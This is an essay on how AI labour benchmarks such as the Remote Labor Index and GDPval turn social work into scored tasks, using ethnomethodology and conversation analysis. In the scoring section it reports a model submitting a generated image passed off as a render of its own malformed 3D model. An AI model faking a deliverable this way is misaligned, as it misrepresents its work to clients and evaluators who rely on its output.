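# What AI benchmarks leave out when they turn social activities into tasks

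## Benchmarks, ethnomethodology and conversation analysis: the basic ideas

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, letters from unhappy customers or negotiations with an opponent. The scoring rule may be a list of right answers, a program that checks the output, or a panel of judges who pick the better of two replies. When a developer announces "human-level" performance, it is comparing the system with a human baseline, the score that some group of people reached on the tasks. Strictly, this means only that the system did at least as well as those people on those tasks, scored that way. Most readers take it to mean that the system can do the activity the tasks stand for, such as advising a client or looking after a patient, about as well as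 a person can.

The step from the first claim to the second is short for long division but longer for advising, bargaining and caring. People do these things with one another, and a task with a fixed input and a scored output may keep only some of what they do. To say exactly what a task leaves out, we need a vocabulary for describing how people do things together. Sociologists in two related schools, ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, have been developing one since the mid-twentieth century.

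### Garfinkel's question

Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make their activities orderly and understandable to one another. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded it in the 1950s. In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)*, a conference paper first published in full sixty years later, Garfinkel (2019) explained the name by analogy with "ethnomedicine", anthropologists' term for what the members of a society themselves believe about illness. Ethnomethodology likewise deals with people's own methodology, meaning how they decide what counts as a fact, what makes sense, and what they can safely act on. Physicists, jurors, business executives and children all need such methods. People share these methods and, in Garfinkel's phrase, "hold each other to a knowledge of" them.

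His question was how people manage, on the spot, to make what they are doing recognizable as a queue, a joke or a medical examination. Part of the answer is accountability, which here means that people act so that others can recognize what they are doing, and that others can question it, ask for an explanation or find fault. Someone who stops behind the last person at a bus stop shows by where she stands that she is queuing. If she walks to the front instead, the others can ask her what she thinks she is doing.

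Garfinkel's second idea, indexicality, is that what words or instructions mean depends on the occasion of their use. "Here" and "tomorrow" are obvious cases, but Garfinkel thought that all talk works this way. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he described a classroom exercise that illustrates the idea. He asked students to write down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. The right-hand column was longer. Garfinkel then asked for more accuracy and clarity, and the students wrote more, but each explanation contained new phrases that needed explaining. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what he could read literally on the page, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible.

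Instructions and agreements have the same gap. Garfinkel called what fills it the "et cetera" clause, an unstated understanding that the parties will deal sensibly with whatever the words don't cover. A neighbour who agrees to water the plants for a week is not told to skip the plastic one, or to telephone if she finds the kitchen flooded. The owner could write both points down, but following them would take the same good sense (how wet is flooded?), so longer instructions would still leave a gap. Instructions are still useful, and people follow recipes and timetables every day. Garfinkel's point is that the person following an instruction supplies the rest by judging what the instruction is for, and that others can call her to account for that judgement. He found the same thing in the way a clinic kept its records.

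### A request in five turns

Harvey Sacks, a sociologist strongly influenced by Garfinkel, applied this interest in everyday methods to tape-recorded talk. With Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, he started conversation analysis, the study of recorded, naturally occurring talk to find out how people build actions turn by turn. Conversation analysts insist on recordings as evidence, but an invented exchange can introduce the terms.

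Ines and Colin work in the same residential care home. Ines asks, "Colin, you couldn't do my Thursday, could you?" (turn 1). Colin says, "Tuesday?" (turn 2). Ines says, "Thursday, the late" (turn 3). After about a second, Colin says, "Ooh. Well, I've got Mum on Thursdays. I could if you took my Sunday" (turn 4). Ines replies, "Sunday's fine. I owe you one" (turn 5).

The exchange is built around a request and a response to it. Conversation analysts call such a pair of actions an adjacency pair. Other kinds include question and answer, greeting and greeting, and complaint and denial. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how the first part of a pair constrains what should come next. Ines's request in turn 1 gets its response only in turn 4, after a second, smaller pair ("Tuesday?" and "Thursday"). Both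 speakers keep track of the request, which still needs a response once they have settled the day.

This "should" expresses a norm, and people break it often enough. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, compares it to buying a round in a pub. Nobody notices when a drinker buys the next round, but if he doesn't, the others notice and look for a reason, and if they find none, they may punish him. Similarly, in conversation, an expected response goes unnoticed, an odd one makes the listener look for an explanation, and one that nobody can explain risks a sanction. Wallis, a computer scientist, applied this to recorded calls between people and automated travel-booking systems. After over a quarter of the calls, the caller did not want to use the system regularly. He treated swearing as the sanction, searched the transcripts for it, and worked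 backwards to the machine's turn that had provoked it. He traced the trouble to the systems' inability to cope when the caller also tried to steer the conversation.

Turn 2 is an example of repair, the practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. If Colin had said "What?", Ines would have learned only that something had gone wrong. From "Tuesday?" she can tell that he caught the request but is unsure about the day, so she corrects only the day. Sacks and colleagues noticed that short questions of this type select the previous speaker as the one who must talk next. They also found that repair has some priority, in that a person raising a problem of understanding can win the turn from someone who started speaking earlier.

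A second of silence follows turn 3. Sacks and colleagues proposed a small set of rules for who speaks when, which apply again at each point where a turn could be complete. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person should speak. If not, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may go on. Under these rules, a silence can belong to a particular person. Ines's request selected Colin and is still unanswered, so this silence is his, and she can hear it as a sign that a plain yes is not coming.

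She is hearing preference, which means that the responses a first action makes relevant are not treated equally. The term does not describe what Colin would like, and he may be happy to give up his Sunday. Granting a request is the preferred response, and people tend to do it at once and in few words. Refusing is dispreferred, and refusals tend to arrive late, behind a "well", with a reason attached. Without a reason, Ines would have to supply one herself, and the ones that come to mind (he dislikes her, she asks too often) are unpleasant. The delay also gives her a moment to withdraw or soften the request before he refuses it. Colin's turn 4 begins exactly as a refusal would, but he then grants the request with a condition. Ines had prepared for a refusal from the start by asking "you couldn't, could you?", which makes "no" easy to say.

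Nearly every phrase in the exchange also shows recipient design, which means that people shape what they say for the particular person they are talking to. Sacks and colleagues suggest that this may be the most general principle that makes one conversation different from another, and they found it in the choice of words and topics and in how people begin and end their talk. "My Thursday" and "the late" are enough for a colleague who knows the rota. Colin's "I've got Mum" works as an excuse because Ines already knows that he looks after his mother. Both of them would have had to say more to a temporary worker from an agency, and Ines might not have asked one at all.

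The most useful idea for studying tests is that each turn displays how its speaker understood the previous one. Turn 2 reveals a mishearing before Colin can agree to the wrong day. In turn 5, Ines treats turn 4 as an offer, though she could have treated it as a polite refusal. If she had misunderstood, Colin could have corrected her in turn 6. Sacks and colleagues pointed out that researchers can use these displays too. An analyst of turn 4 does not have to guess Colin's thoughts, because Ines's reply shows what she took him to be doing. Sacks and colleagues called this a proof procedure and noted that it is not available for literary and other texts. It is also unavailable when a written answer goes straight to a grader, because the person who asked does not get a turn to respond.

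Even from a few recordings, conversation analysis can give strong evidence that a practice exists and of how it works, but it gives weak evidence of how often the practice occurs unless somebody counts. Wallis, who discusses only two calls in detail, cites the methodologist Paul ten Have's remark that a handful of sparrows is enough to learn what a sparrow is. Sacks and colleagues were cautious about whether their rules hold across cultures. They vouched for their own recordings, mentioned work on Thai and on a New Guinea creole that seemed to agree, and said that only more recordings could settle the matter.

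### Three parts of an activity

The exchange between Ines and Colin has an interactional part, a normative part and a relational part, and a test can leave out any of them.

The interactional part is the turn-by-turn coordination through which participants work out what they are doing. It includes the repair in turns 2 and 3, the silence, and the deal itself, since Ines and Colin worked out its terms as they talked. Ines did not arrive with an offer to work on Sunday, and Colin may not have thought of asking for it until he heard which day she meant.

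The normative part is the rights, duties and responsibilities that participants hold one another to. Ines's request obliges Colin to respond, and his mention of his mother shows that he thinks a plain refusal would need an excuse. The duties are heavier after turn 5. If Colin doesn't turn up on Thursday evening, Ines has a right to complain, and the manager will want an explanation from both of them.

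The relational part of an activity is what it does to the ties between the people involved, such as trust, standing and future dealings. The clearest sign of it is "I owe you one." By saying this, Ines thanks Colin and gives him grounds to ask her for something one day. She doesn't literally owe him anything, since they are trading one shift for another, but she did the asking, and he has to find someone to sit with his mother.

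Ethnomethodologists would be wary of separating these parts, with some reason, because they are aspects of one activity. Turn 4 alone moves the talk forward, gives an excuse that Colin owes, and spares Ines a rebuff. Separating them is still useful for identifying which of them a particular test has dropped.

"Context", the usual word for what a test lacks, is too vague. Sacks and colleagues admitted that they could not state its scope, and settled for the places, times and identities of the people talking. A tester could put facts of that kind in a prompt, such as that Colin cares for his mother on Thursdays and that Ines covered for him in March. The system would then have plenty of context, but no colleague would be waiting for its answer or entitled to complain about it.

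The term "tacit knowledge" comes closer but doesn't fit, because it usually means what a person can do but cannot put into words, like keeping a bicycle upright. That places the missing element inside one person's head, whereas Ines can hear Colin's hesitation and a microphone can record it. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) write of aspects of social life that are "tacit but observable". They add that Garfinkel meant that the practices are so routine that competent people manage them without planning and see no need to spell them out, not that people act without thinking.

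"Soft skills" are traits such as tact or warmth, and an employer could rate Ines and Colin on them separately. An AI system might have a faultless manner and score well on all of them. The favour Ines now owes is not a trait of either person, so an employer could not find it by rating either of them.

### What researchers have studied so far

Research that applies these ideas to AI is scattered. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 publications, counting as AI any technology that a study presents in a role normally filled by people, such as driver, tutor or telephone caller. Most of the studies use the tools of conversation analysis, especially turn-taking and repair, and they cluster around three themes: how people open and close an interaction with a machine, what happens when the two misunderstand each other, and what people do without words. Garfinkel was interested in chatbots as early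 as the 1960s. Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis have since diverged somewhat. Critics say that conversation analysis has moved towards linguistics and its general patterns, whereas Garfinkel wanted descriptions that stay close to the concrete case.

The review has two limits that matter for benchmarks. Mlynář and colleagues submitted it in June 2023, so it can contain little about the assistants built on large language models that hundreds of millions of people have started using since. It also covers only studies of people dealing with a machine, which mostly excludes how people make tests by writing tasks and grading outputs. Mlynář and colleagues concede that the field has influenced research into human–machine interaction but has done little to change how engineers design and test their products. Applying the field to benchmarks therefore means extending findings about talk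 to a practice that its researchers have seldom examined directly.

Suppose someone turned the care home conversation into a benchmark task. The input would be a rota and a list of who is free, the output would be a new rota, and the scoring rule would check that every shift has a worker. A program could pass in a fraction of a second. Leaving out the three parts perhaps doesn't matter if the claim is only that software can fill a rota. It does matter if the claim is that software can do what Ines did, because the score doesn't measure most of that. The omission can also put the software at a disadvantage, because Colin was free to ask "Tuesday?", while a system that receives one message and can reply only once has to guess.

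## How a job becomes a benchmark task, step by step

Turning the care home rota into a task took a few lines because the example was small and invented. For paid work, task formalization (converting an activity into an input, an expected output and a scoring rule) takes a team of researchers and a lot of help from the people who do the work. The team selects which work to test, specifies each piece in writing, isolates it from the people around it, decides how to score the result, and names the benchmark.

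Two benchmarks have unusually full records of how their makers turned jobs into tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for hiring people by the job. It tested whether AI agents, meaning models that can use software and work through many steps alone, could deliver something as good. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for salaried occupations, with 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work.

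Both procedures end in the same mathematical object. There is a list of items x₁ to xₙ, each consisting of a written brief and perhaps some files. For each item a person has produced a deliverable h(x), the human baseline, and the AI system produces its own deliverable a(x). A scoring rule s compares the two and returns a number, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The benchmark score is the average:

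score = [ s(a(x₁), h(x₁)) + … + s(a(xₙ), h(xₙ)) ] / n

Anything that leaves no trace in the brief or the two deliverables cannot change this number. The averaging also treats each item as unrelated to the others, although a designer's tenth logo for the same client differs from her first because by then she knows what he hates and he knows she is reliable.

### Selecting the work

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues removed those that did not suit a standardized test, which left 43 according to their main text and 45 according to their appendix. The finished benchmark contains projects from 23 categories. The appendix lists nine criteria for keeping a category. In the table below, the criteria and examples come from Mazeika and colleagues. This report adds the last column, which shows what else the test loses when the work is excluded.

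| Criterion for keeping a category | Example of what fails | What leaves with it |
|---|---|---|
| People can do the work remotely, without physical labour | Local photography | Work that depends on being there |
| Most jobs are complete projects | Open-ended, long-term contractor roles | Working relationships that outlast one job |
| One freelancer can do it independently | Work that needs a team | Coordination with colleagues |
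| It does not inherently require dealing with the client | Tutoring | Turn-by-turn work with the person served |
| It does not involve the client's live services | Testing a client's website | Access that a client grants on trust |
| It involves no scraping of websites without permission | Copying data from sites that forbid bots | Little that concerns client and freelancer |
| Evaluators can judge the result on the spot | Search engine optimization | Consequences that take time to appear |
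| It is not in a specially excluded group | Content writing, most legal work | Work AI already does well, and confidential work |
| Evaluators can view the result in a web browser | Desktop applications | Mostly a matter of file types |

The team dropped 18 categories outright on these grounds. Judging by their names, six consist largely of dealing with people: personal and professional coaching, recruiting and human resources, project management, community management, customer service and tech support, and product management. The other twelve are performing arts, photography, immigration law, public law, digital marketing, marketing and brand strategy, desktop development, mobile development, quality-assurance testing, content writing, professional and business writing, and sales copywriting.

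Leaving out the three kinds of writing made the AI score lower than it would have been on a fair sample of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many such projects, so the team would have learned little from including them. That is sensible in a test meant to track progress. It is also evidence against the complaint that benchmark designers pick only what suits AI.

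The word "inherently" in the fourth criterion matters more than it seems to. Tutoring inherently requires a pupil, so it goes. Logo design stays, because someone can draw a logo without ever speaking to the client, even if designers usually prefer to talk first. The criterion therefore removes jobs that consist of interaction and keeps jobs that merely involve it, and the interaction in those has to come out at a later step. One survivor is a category called "Language Tutoring & Interpretation". Since the team excluded tutoring itself, whatever remains under that heading must be something a freelancer can hand over as a file. (The evaluators' viewing software can open decks for the flashcard program Anki, which may be a clue.)

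Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the predominantly digital occupations in them that earn the most in total. They counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, as digital, using the task lists in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The resulting 44 occupations include registered nurses, social workers, customer service representatives, police supervisors and concierges. The team then excluded tasks that involve communication between individuals, physical work, extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or proprietary software, so the concierge tasks involve no conversation with guests.

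Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect expensive models to matter most. Their objection is about where AI will have an effect, and accepting it would not put guests back into the tasks.

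### Specifying it in writing

Each Remote Labor Index project has a brief under three standard headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables. The freelancer who did the original job supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the client's phrasing where they could. They regard this as a guarantee that the brief contains enough information. It probably does, but the brief also reflects hindsight, because a freelancer selling a finished project to a research team knows which details turned out to matter, while a client posting a job does not yet know.

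In one published example, a client wants designs for a bathroom and furniture layouts for an apartment, starting from a scanned floor plan and photographs. The brief states that a door leads from the living room to the veranda, requests a plan of the toilet installation and adds "no further details required". These remarks read like answers to questions, and perhaps they are, since the team went back to freelancers for clarifications and missing materials when a project needed them. The designer must also produce six furniture layouts, pick one as "final" and draw detailed plans for it. In an ordinary commission, the person who is going to live there would probably make that choice.

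So there was repair, like Colin's "Tuesday?", but it took place between freelancers and researchers before the task was finished. The GDPval tasks went through even more repair, with each receiving five human reviews on average and its author revising it between reviews. One reviewer worked in the relevant occupation and confirmed that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the context provided. This standard is sensible, but it leaves Garfinkel's "et cetera" clause in place, because the instructions need only be complete for a reader who already knows the trade.

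Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this preparation by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They cut details such as where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and struggled especially to work out the missing context. The drop shows that some of its score on the full version depended on work that the task writers had done for it. Professionals would presumably also have done worse if they had received the same short prompts and no chance to reply, so the experiment does not show that the model is worse than people at coping with a vague request. It tested only GPT-5, and its win rates do not match the main results because it used an earlier version of the task set.

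### Isolating it from other people

Mazeika and colleagues gave the agents the brief and the files with a prompt that included the sentence "Do not ask any questions." In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, point out that GDPval tasks are also one-shot: the system receives a single prompt and returns one set of outputs. They contrast this with how people work, which often involves extended exchanges to find out what the other person wants, settle the requirements and give feedback.

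On Upwork, the client and freelancer interact throughout the job. A client posts it, freelancers write proposals, and the client chooses one, often after exchanging messages. During the work, either side can ask a question, send a draft or try to change the terms. Afterwards the client can leave a rating that future clients will see. Suppose a bakery owner orders a logo that looks "more modern". A good designer may find out that he has just lost customers to a chain across the street, suggest that he keep the old lettering because regulars recognize it, and warn him that the colours he likes will print badly on paper bags. If he insists on the colours anyway, he can't fairly blame her for the bags. The final file shows the old lettering but not the reason for it, the warning, or the owner's willingness to hire her again.

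Removing the exchange with the client makes AI look worse than it is in comparisons with people, because the human deliverable may have benefited from questions and drafts, while the agent has to match it from the brief alone. An agent that would have asked which of six layouts the client preferred has to guess, and if it guesses badly, the evaluators mark it down for something a freelancer could have settled in one message. Removing the exchange also makes AI look better than it is, because the agent starts from a brief that other people have completed and checked. Real clients rarely provide one, and getting the necessary information out of them is a large part of some jobs. Neither paper includes an experiment that would show which effect is larger.

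The designers had practical reasons for isolating the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues wanted each project to be self-contained and reproducible. If agents could question a person, two agents might receive different answers, and the one with the more talkative client might score higher. Live clients would also add to the cost, since a benchmark would have to pay someone to wait for questions, and GDPval's graders already took more than an hour over each comparison. Privacy was another reason, as both teams had to keep personal information out. Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones.

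The Remote Labor Index team also kept 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers couldn't train models on them. This protects the test but makes it hard for outsiders to inspect. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, one of its benchmark reviews, has the label "Not enough info" where other benchmarks get a verdict.

These are all good reasons if the aim is to compare systems under equal conditions, but the omitted exchanges are still part of the job.

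### Scoring the deliverable

In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the human one and the brief. Each evaluator gives it a 1 if a "reasonable client" would not accept it as the commissioned work, a 2 if it is as good as the human deliverable, or a 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and a 2 or 3 counts as success. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to overlook minor flaws in the agent's deliverable if the human one had similar flaws. They had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards.

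The reasonable client stands in for the real client who commissioned the work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this perspective to reduce subjectivity, so that evaluators would not simply follow their own taste. But the original freelancer was working for a particular person's taste. An evaluator who never met the client cannot see how the work was tailored to them (its recipient design), and that tailoring might even count against the freelancer. If the bakery owner liked purple, the freelancer's purple logo pleased him, but a stranger may well prefer the agent's logo.

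The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Some of that agreement came easily in 2025 because many deliverables were corrupt, incomplete or obviously poor, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as AI work improved. Software has not adequately replaced these evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, describes an automated judge that the benchmark's team had tuned to match human verdicts on older models. It passed 17.9% of the projects completed by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

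One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows what the automated judge can miss and what a score of 0 leaves out. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly rendered from its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this. The scoring rule gives both a faked render and a corrupted file a 0, but a client who had paid for the work would ask for a new copy of the corrupted file and an explanation for the fake.

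Benchmark designers also choose how to average the results. When Mazeika and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Human professionals had charged $143,991 for all the projects and $1,720 for the ones Manus completed successfully, so its success rate by dollar value was about 1.2%. Both figures are correct, but the headline score of 2.5% gives a cheap advertisement the same weight as an expensive architectural job.

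Over the next thirteen months, the best agents went from failing almost every project to matching the professional on about two in five. The top score was 4.17% in early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, and 15.8% in July, with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

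Part of this rise comes from better working conditions. In 2025, agents that ran in Scale AI's desktop environment had one hour per session by default. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. The team had also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work "the way a demanding client would" and sends it back for revision. Better conditions don't explain the whole rise, though. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the team had extended the time limit and installed more software. The critic restores something like feedback on a draft, but it has read the same brief as the worker, so it can catch a missing file and still miss something the client wanted but forgot to write down.

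GDPval uses a similar comparison. Professionals from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled deliverables, and the score is the model's win rate against the human expert, with ties either included or listed separately. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running GDPval tasks in September 2026, but its version ranks models against one another and so has no human win rate. It also records how many "turns" a model needs per task, where a turn is a step in the model's own work and no one else takes turns. GPT-6 Astra needs 24 and Claude Fable 5.1 needs 60.

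### From a win rate to time saved

A deliverable that appears in minutes is worth little if someone then has to spend hours checking and redoing it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect with a simple formula. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time she needs for the review, w the model's win rate, and H the time she would need to do the task unaided. On the 220 tasks that the team published, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. For GPT-5, w was 0.39 and M about 4.5 minutes.

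GPT-5 produces the deliverable in 4.5 minutes, compared with 404 for the professional, which makes it about 90 times faster before review and redoing are counted. With both included, T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speed-up is then 404 / 360, or about 1.12, which saves 44 minutes.

By the same formula, using the model saves time only if M + R is smaller than wH, which with these figures requires a win rate above 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so trying it first would have taken a professional longer than doing the task unaided. Even a perfect, instantaneous model would leave the 109 minutes of review, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.7 unless people reviewed faster or stopped reviewing.

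Newer win rates improve the result considerably. The table below is an illustration, because it combines figures from different models. It keeps the 2025 values of H and R and uses the two win rates for GPT-5.2 Pro, without and with ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, though their 39% may include ties. The table also includes a much slower model, Claude Fable 5.2. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it averages 45 minutes per task across a whole collection of tests, not on GDPval alone.

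| Case | M (minutes) | w | Speed-up before review | T (minutes) | Speed-up after review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 4.5 | 0.39 | 90 | 360 | 1.12 |
| Illustration, wins only | 4.5 | 0.60 | 90 | 275 | 1.47 |
| Illustration, wins and ties | 4.5 | 0.74 | 90 | 219 | 1.85 |
| Illustration, slow model, wins only | 45 | 0.60 | 9 | 316 | 1.28 |
| Illustration, slow model, wins and ties | 45 | 0.74 | 9 | 259 | 1.56 |

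These results could be too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that every deliverable that loses the comparison is useless, and many are not. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid just those, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.2.

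They could also be too optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. The clock starts when a complete, repeatedly reviewed brief already exists, but a professional who wants to delegate a task of her own first has to write down what she knows about it. The benchmark's designers did this work of specifying and isolating the task in advance. In the GPT-5 case, 44 minutes of writing would use up the entire saving.

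### Naming the result

Mazeika and colleagues call their benchmark an index of remote labour and its score the "automation rate". They acknowledge that it excludes projects requiring interaction with the client or work in a team, and they warn that an AI with a rate of 100% might still do worse than people on the kinds of work they left out. Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". It left out the warning, though nothing in the test had changed to justify the stronger statement.

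Brand and Burnham conclude that neither benchmark lives up to its name, because remote labour and GDP both include far more than the benchmarks cover. They still think both benchmarks are useful. They expect scores to rise along with the practical value of AI systems, and they expect high scores to change how people work, with less time spent carrying out tasks and more spent planning, delegating and checking. But they don't think a high score implies that whole professions will be automated, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. This seems right. A benchmark can measure very well how AI carries out a finished brief and still be a poor measure of the occupation in its title. Beyond the lack of realism, this is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its name claims.

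Writers can also state openly what a term leaves out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, for the purposes of his essay, as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He immediately adds that this leaves out interacting with other people, and with it most actual jobs. Readers may find the definition too narrow, but they can see what he is claiming.

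Epoch AI has tried a test that starts closer to the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to gather context for themselves. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered 11 tasks and six models, and that the best two averaged 65%. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard for an Epoch employee. Eleven tasks from one research organization can't represent office work in general, but they suggest that at the end of 2026, models that could produce a good deliverable still fell noticeably short of being acceptable colleagues,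 even after rapid progress on cleaner tasks.

### When the work changes to fit the task

The steps so far produce a simplified copy of the work without changing the work itself. Philip Agre, an American scholar who had moved from AI research to the social study of computing, described a process that changes the work too. *Surveillance and Capture* (1994) sets out what has to happen before a computer can track what people do. Designers first divide an activity into basic units. They then write a "grammar of action", a set of rules for how the units may be strung together. In the next stage, imposition, people have to organize their activity to fit the grammar, whether because of rules, software or the layout of a building. The organization can then install equipment to record each unit, and store, analyse and audit the records.

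A toll motorway, for example, has a simple grammar of entrances, stretches of road and exits, and every legal journey is a sequence of these. The operator can charge each driver correctly because the barriers and ramps prevent journeys that the system could not record. Agre thought that designers tend to say they discovered a grammar in the activity, when they partly invented it and the activity then adapted to it.

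Benchmark designers carry out only the analysis and the articulation, so no freelancer has to work differently because a research team bought her old project. But the Remote Labor Index drew on an activity that a company had already organized into units. Mazeika and colleagues considered classifying their projects by O\*NET but found it a poor fit, because it describes the broad, continuing responsibilities of people in long-term jobs. Upwork's categories suited them because the marketplace already deals in separate projects, each with a description and a price. Brand and Burnham similarly say that a clean, self-contained brief is more realistic for freelance work than for office work.

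If AI agents are cheap and good at working from finished briefs, companies have a reason to organize more work this way. They could divide jobs into pieces that need no questions, and train managers to write the briefs. The Remote Labor Index would then be a better guide to such work without any change to the test, because the work would be more like the test. Brand and Burnham's forecast of more delegating and checking suggests such a shift, though nobody has yet shown that it is happening on a large scale outside programming. Whoever writes the brief would still have to ask the bakery owner what he means by "more modern", but that conversation would take place before the timed work began.

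## What workplace studies found in ordinary work

Whether a test loses anything important by leaving out a talk with the bakery owner depends on what the talk contributes to the job. Since the 1960s, ethnomethodologists and researchers close to them have gone into clinics, offices, control rooms and print shops to find out what people at work do with and for one another. Most of them studied work that somebody had described as a series of separate steps, often to build a computer system around the description. Benchmark designers do something similar.

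Workplace studies found social elements almost everywhere, so finding one proves little, and it is more useful to ask what would happen without it. A social element is *constitutive* of an activity if, without it, people have not done the activity, however good the output. It is *instrumental* if it improves the result, though something else might improve it just as much. It is *incidental* if it merely accompanies the work.

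Making a will in England can involve all three. Two witnesses must be present for the signing, or the will is invalid, however well drafted. Talking to a solicitor usually leads to a better will, but a good handbook might do the same. Chatting about the weather makes no difference to the will. How we classify an interaction also depends on how we name the activity, because witnesses are constitutive of making a will but contribute nothing to drafting one.

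### Records written for colleagues

Garfinkel became interested in clinic records when they proved inadequate for one of his own studies. He and his colleagues wanted to use patients' folders to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The folders nearly always gave the patient's sex but usually not the occupation, and they were patchy about what the clinic had done. In "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records" (1967), Garfinkel describes how the team tried to get more complete data. They began to require a degree in sociology of the people who extracted the data and allowed them to draw inferences from what they found, but many items were still missing.

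Garfinkel explained that the staff wrote the folders so they could show, if anyone later questioned a case, that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other as they should have. They were not writing for researchers, and a folder did not have to tell any competent stranger what had happened, as a bank statement should. Nobody could tell in advance what the question would be, and writing everything down would have taken time from other work. A short, vague note was enough for a colleague who knew the clinic and the doctor who wrote it, since she could work out what it must have meant once she knew why she was asking.

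Keeping the notes short was instrumental, because it saved time. Being able to answer for a patient's treatment was constitutive, at least of treatment by a clinic rather than a series of helpful conversations. But a record kept one way for good reasons is not necessarily good for every purpose. Because of the gaps, the researchers could not use the folders to answer their sensible question about who received treatment.

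Accounting should be easier to describe as steps, because accountants have explicit standards for a complete record. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied an office that paid suppliers on behalf of a large corporation. The official procedure was to match the purchase order with the receiving department's list and the supplier's invoice, check the prices and tax, pay, and file everything together.

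Suchman recorded a clerk, K, and her supervisor, R, dealing with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the file contained paid invoices only for items 3 and 8. The supplier said payment for items 6 and 7 would complete the order. So items 1, 2, 4 and 5 had arrived, but apparently nobody had billed the office for them.

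After a long search, K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page and that the first page was missing. She confirmed this from the tax. The page listed three units of item 8 at $156, but the tax was $117. Even if each unit cost $156, the tax rate would be 25%, so the invoice had to cover other goods. The missing page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the office had already paid for them. R told K to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page in return.

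Once staff had established what the office owed, they paid it as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards. Suchman saw the "smooth flow" in the official procedure as a result that staff work towards. In her view, the procedure describes what the finished file should look like more than how to produce it, so staff who filled in the documents later were not faking anything.

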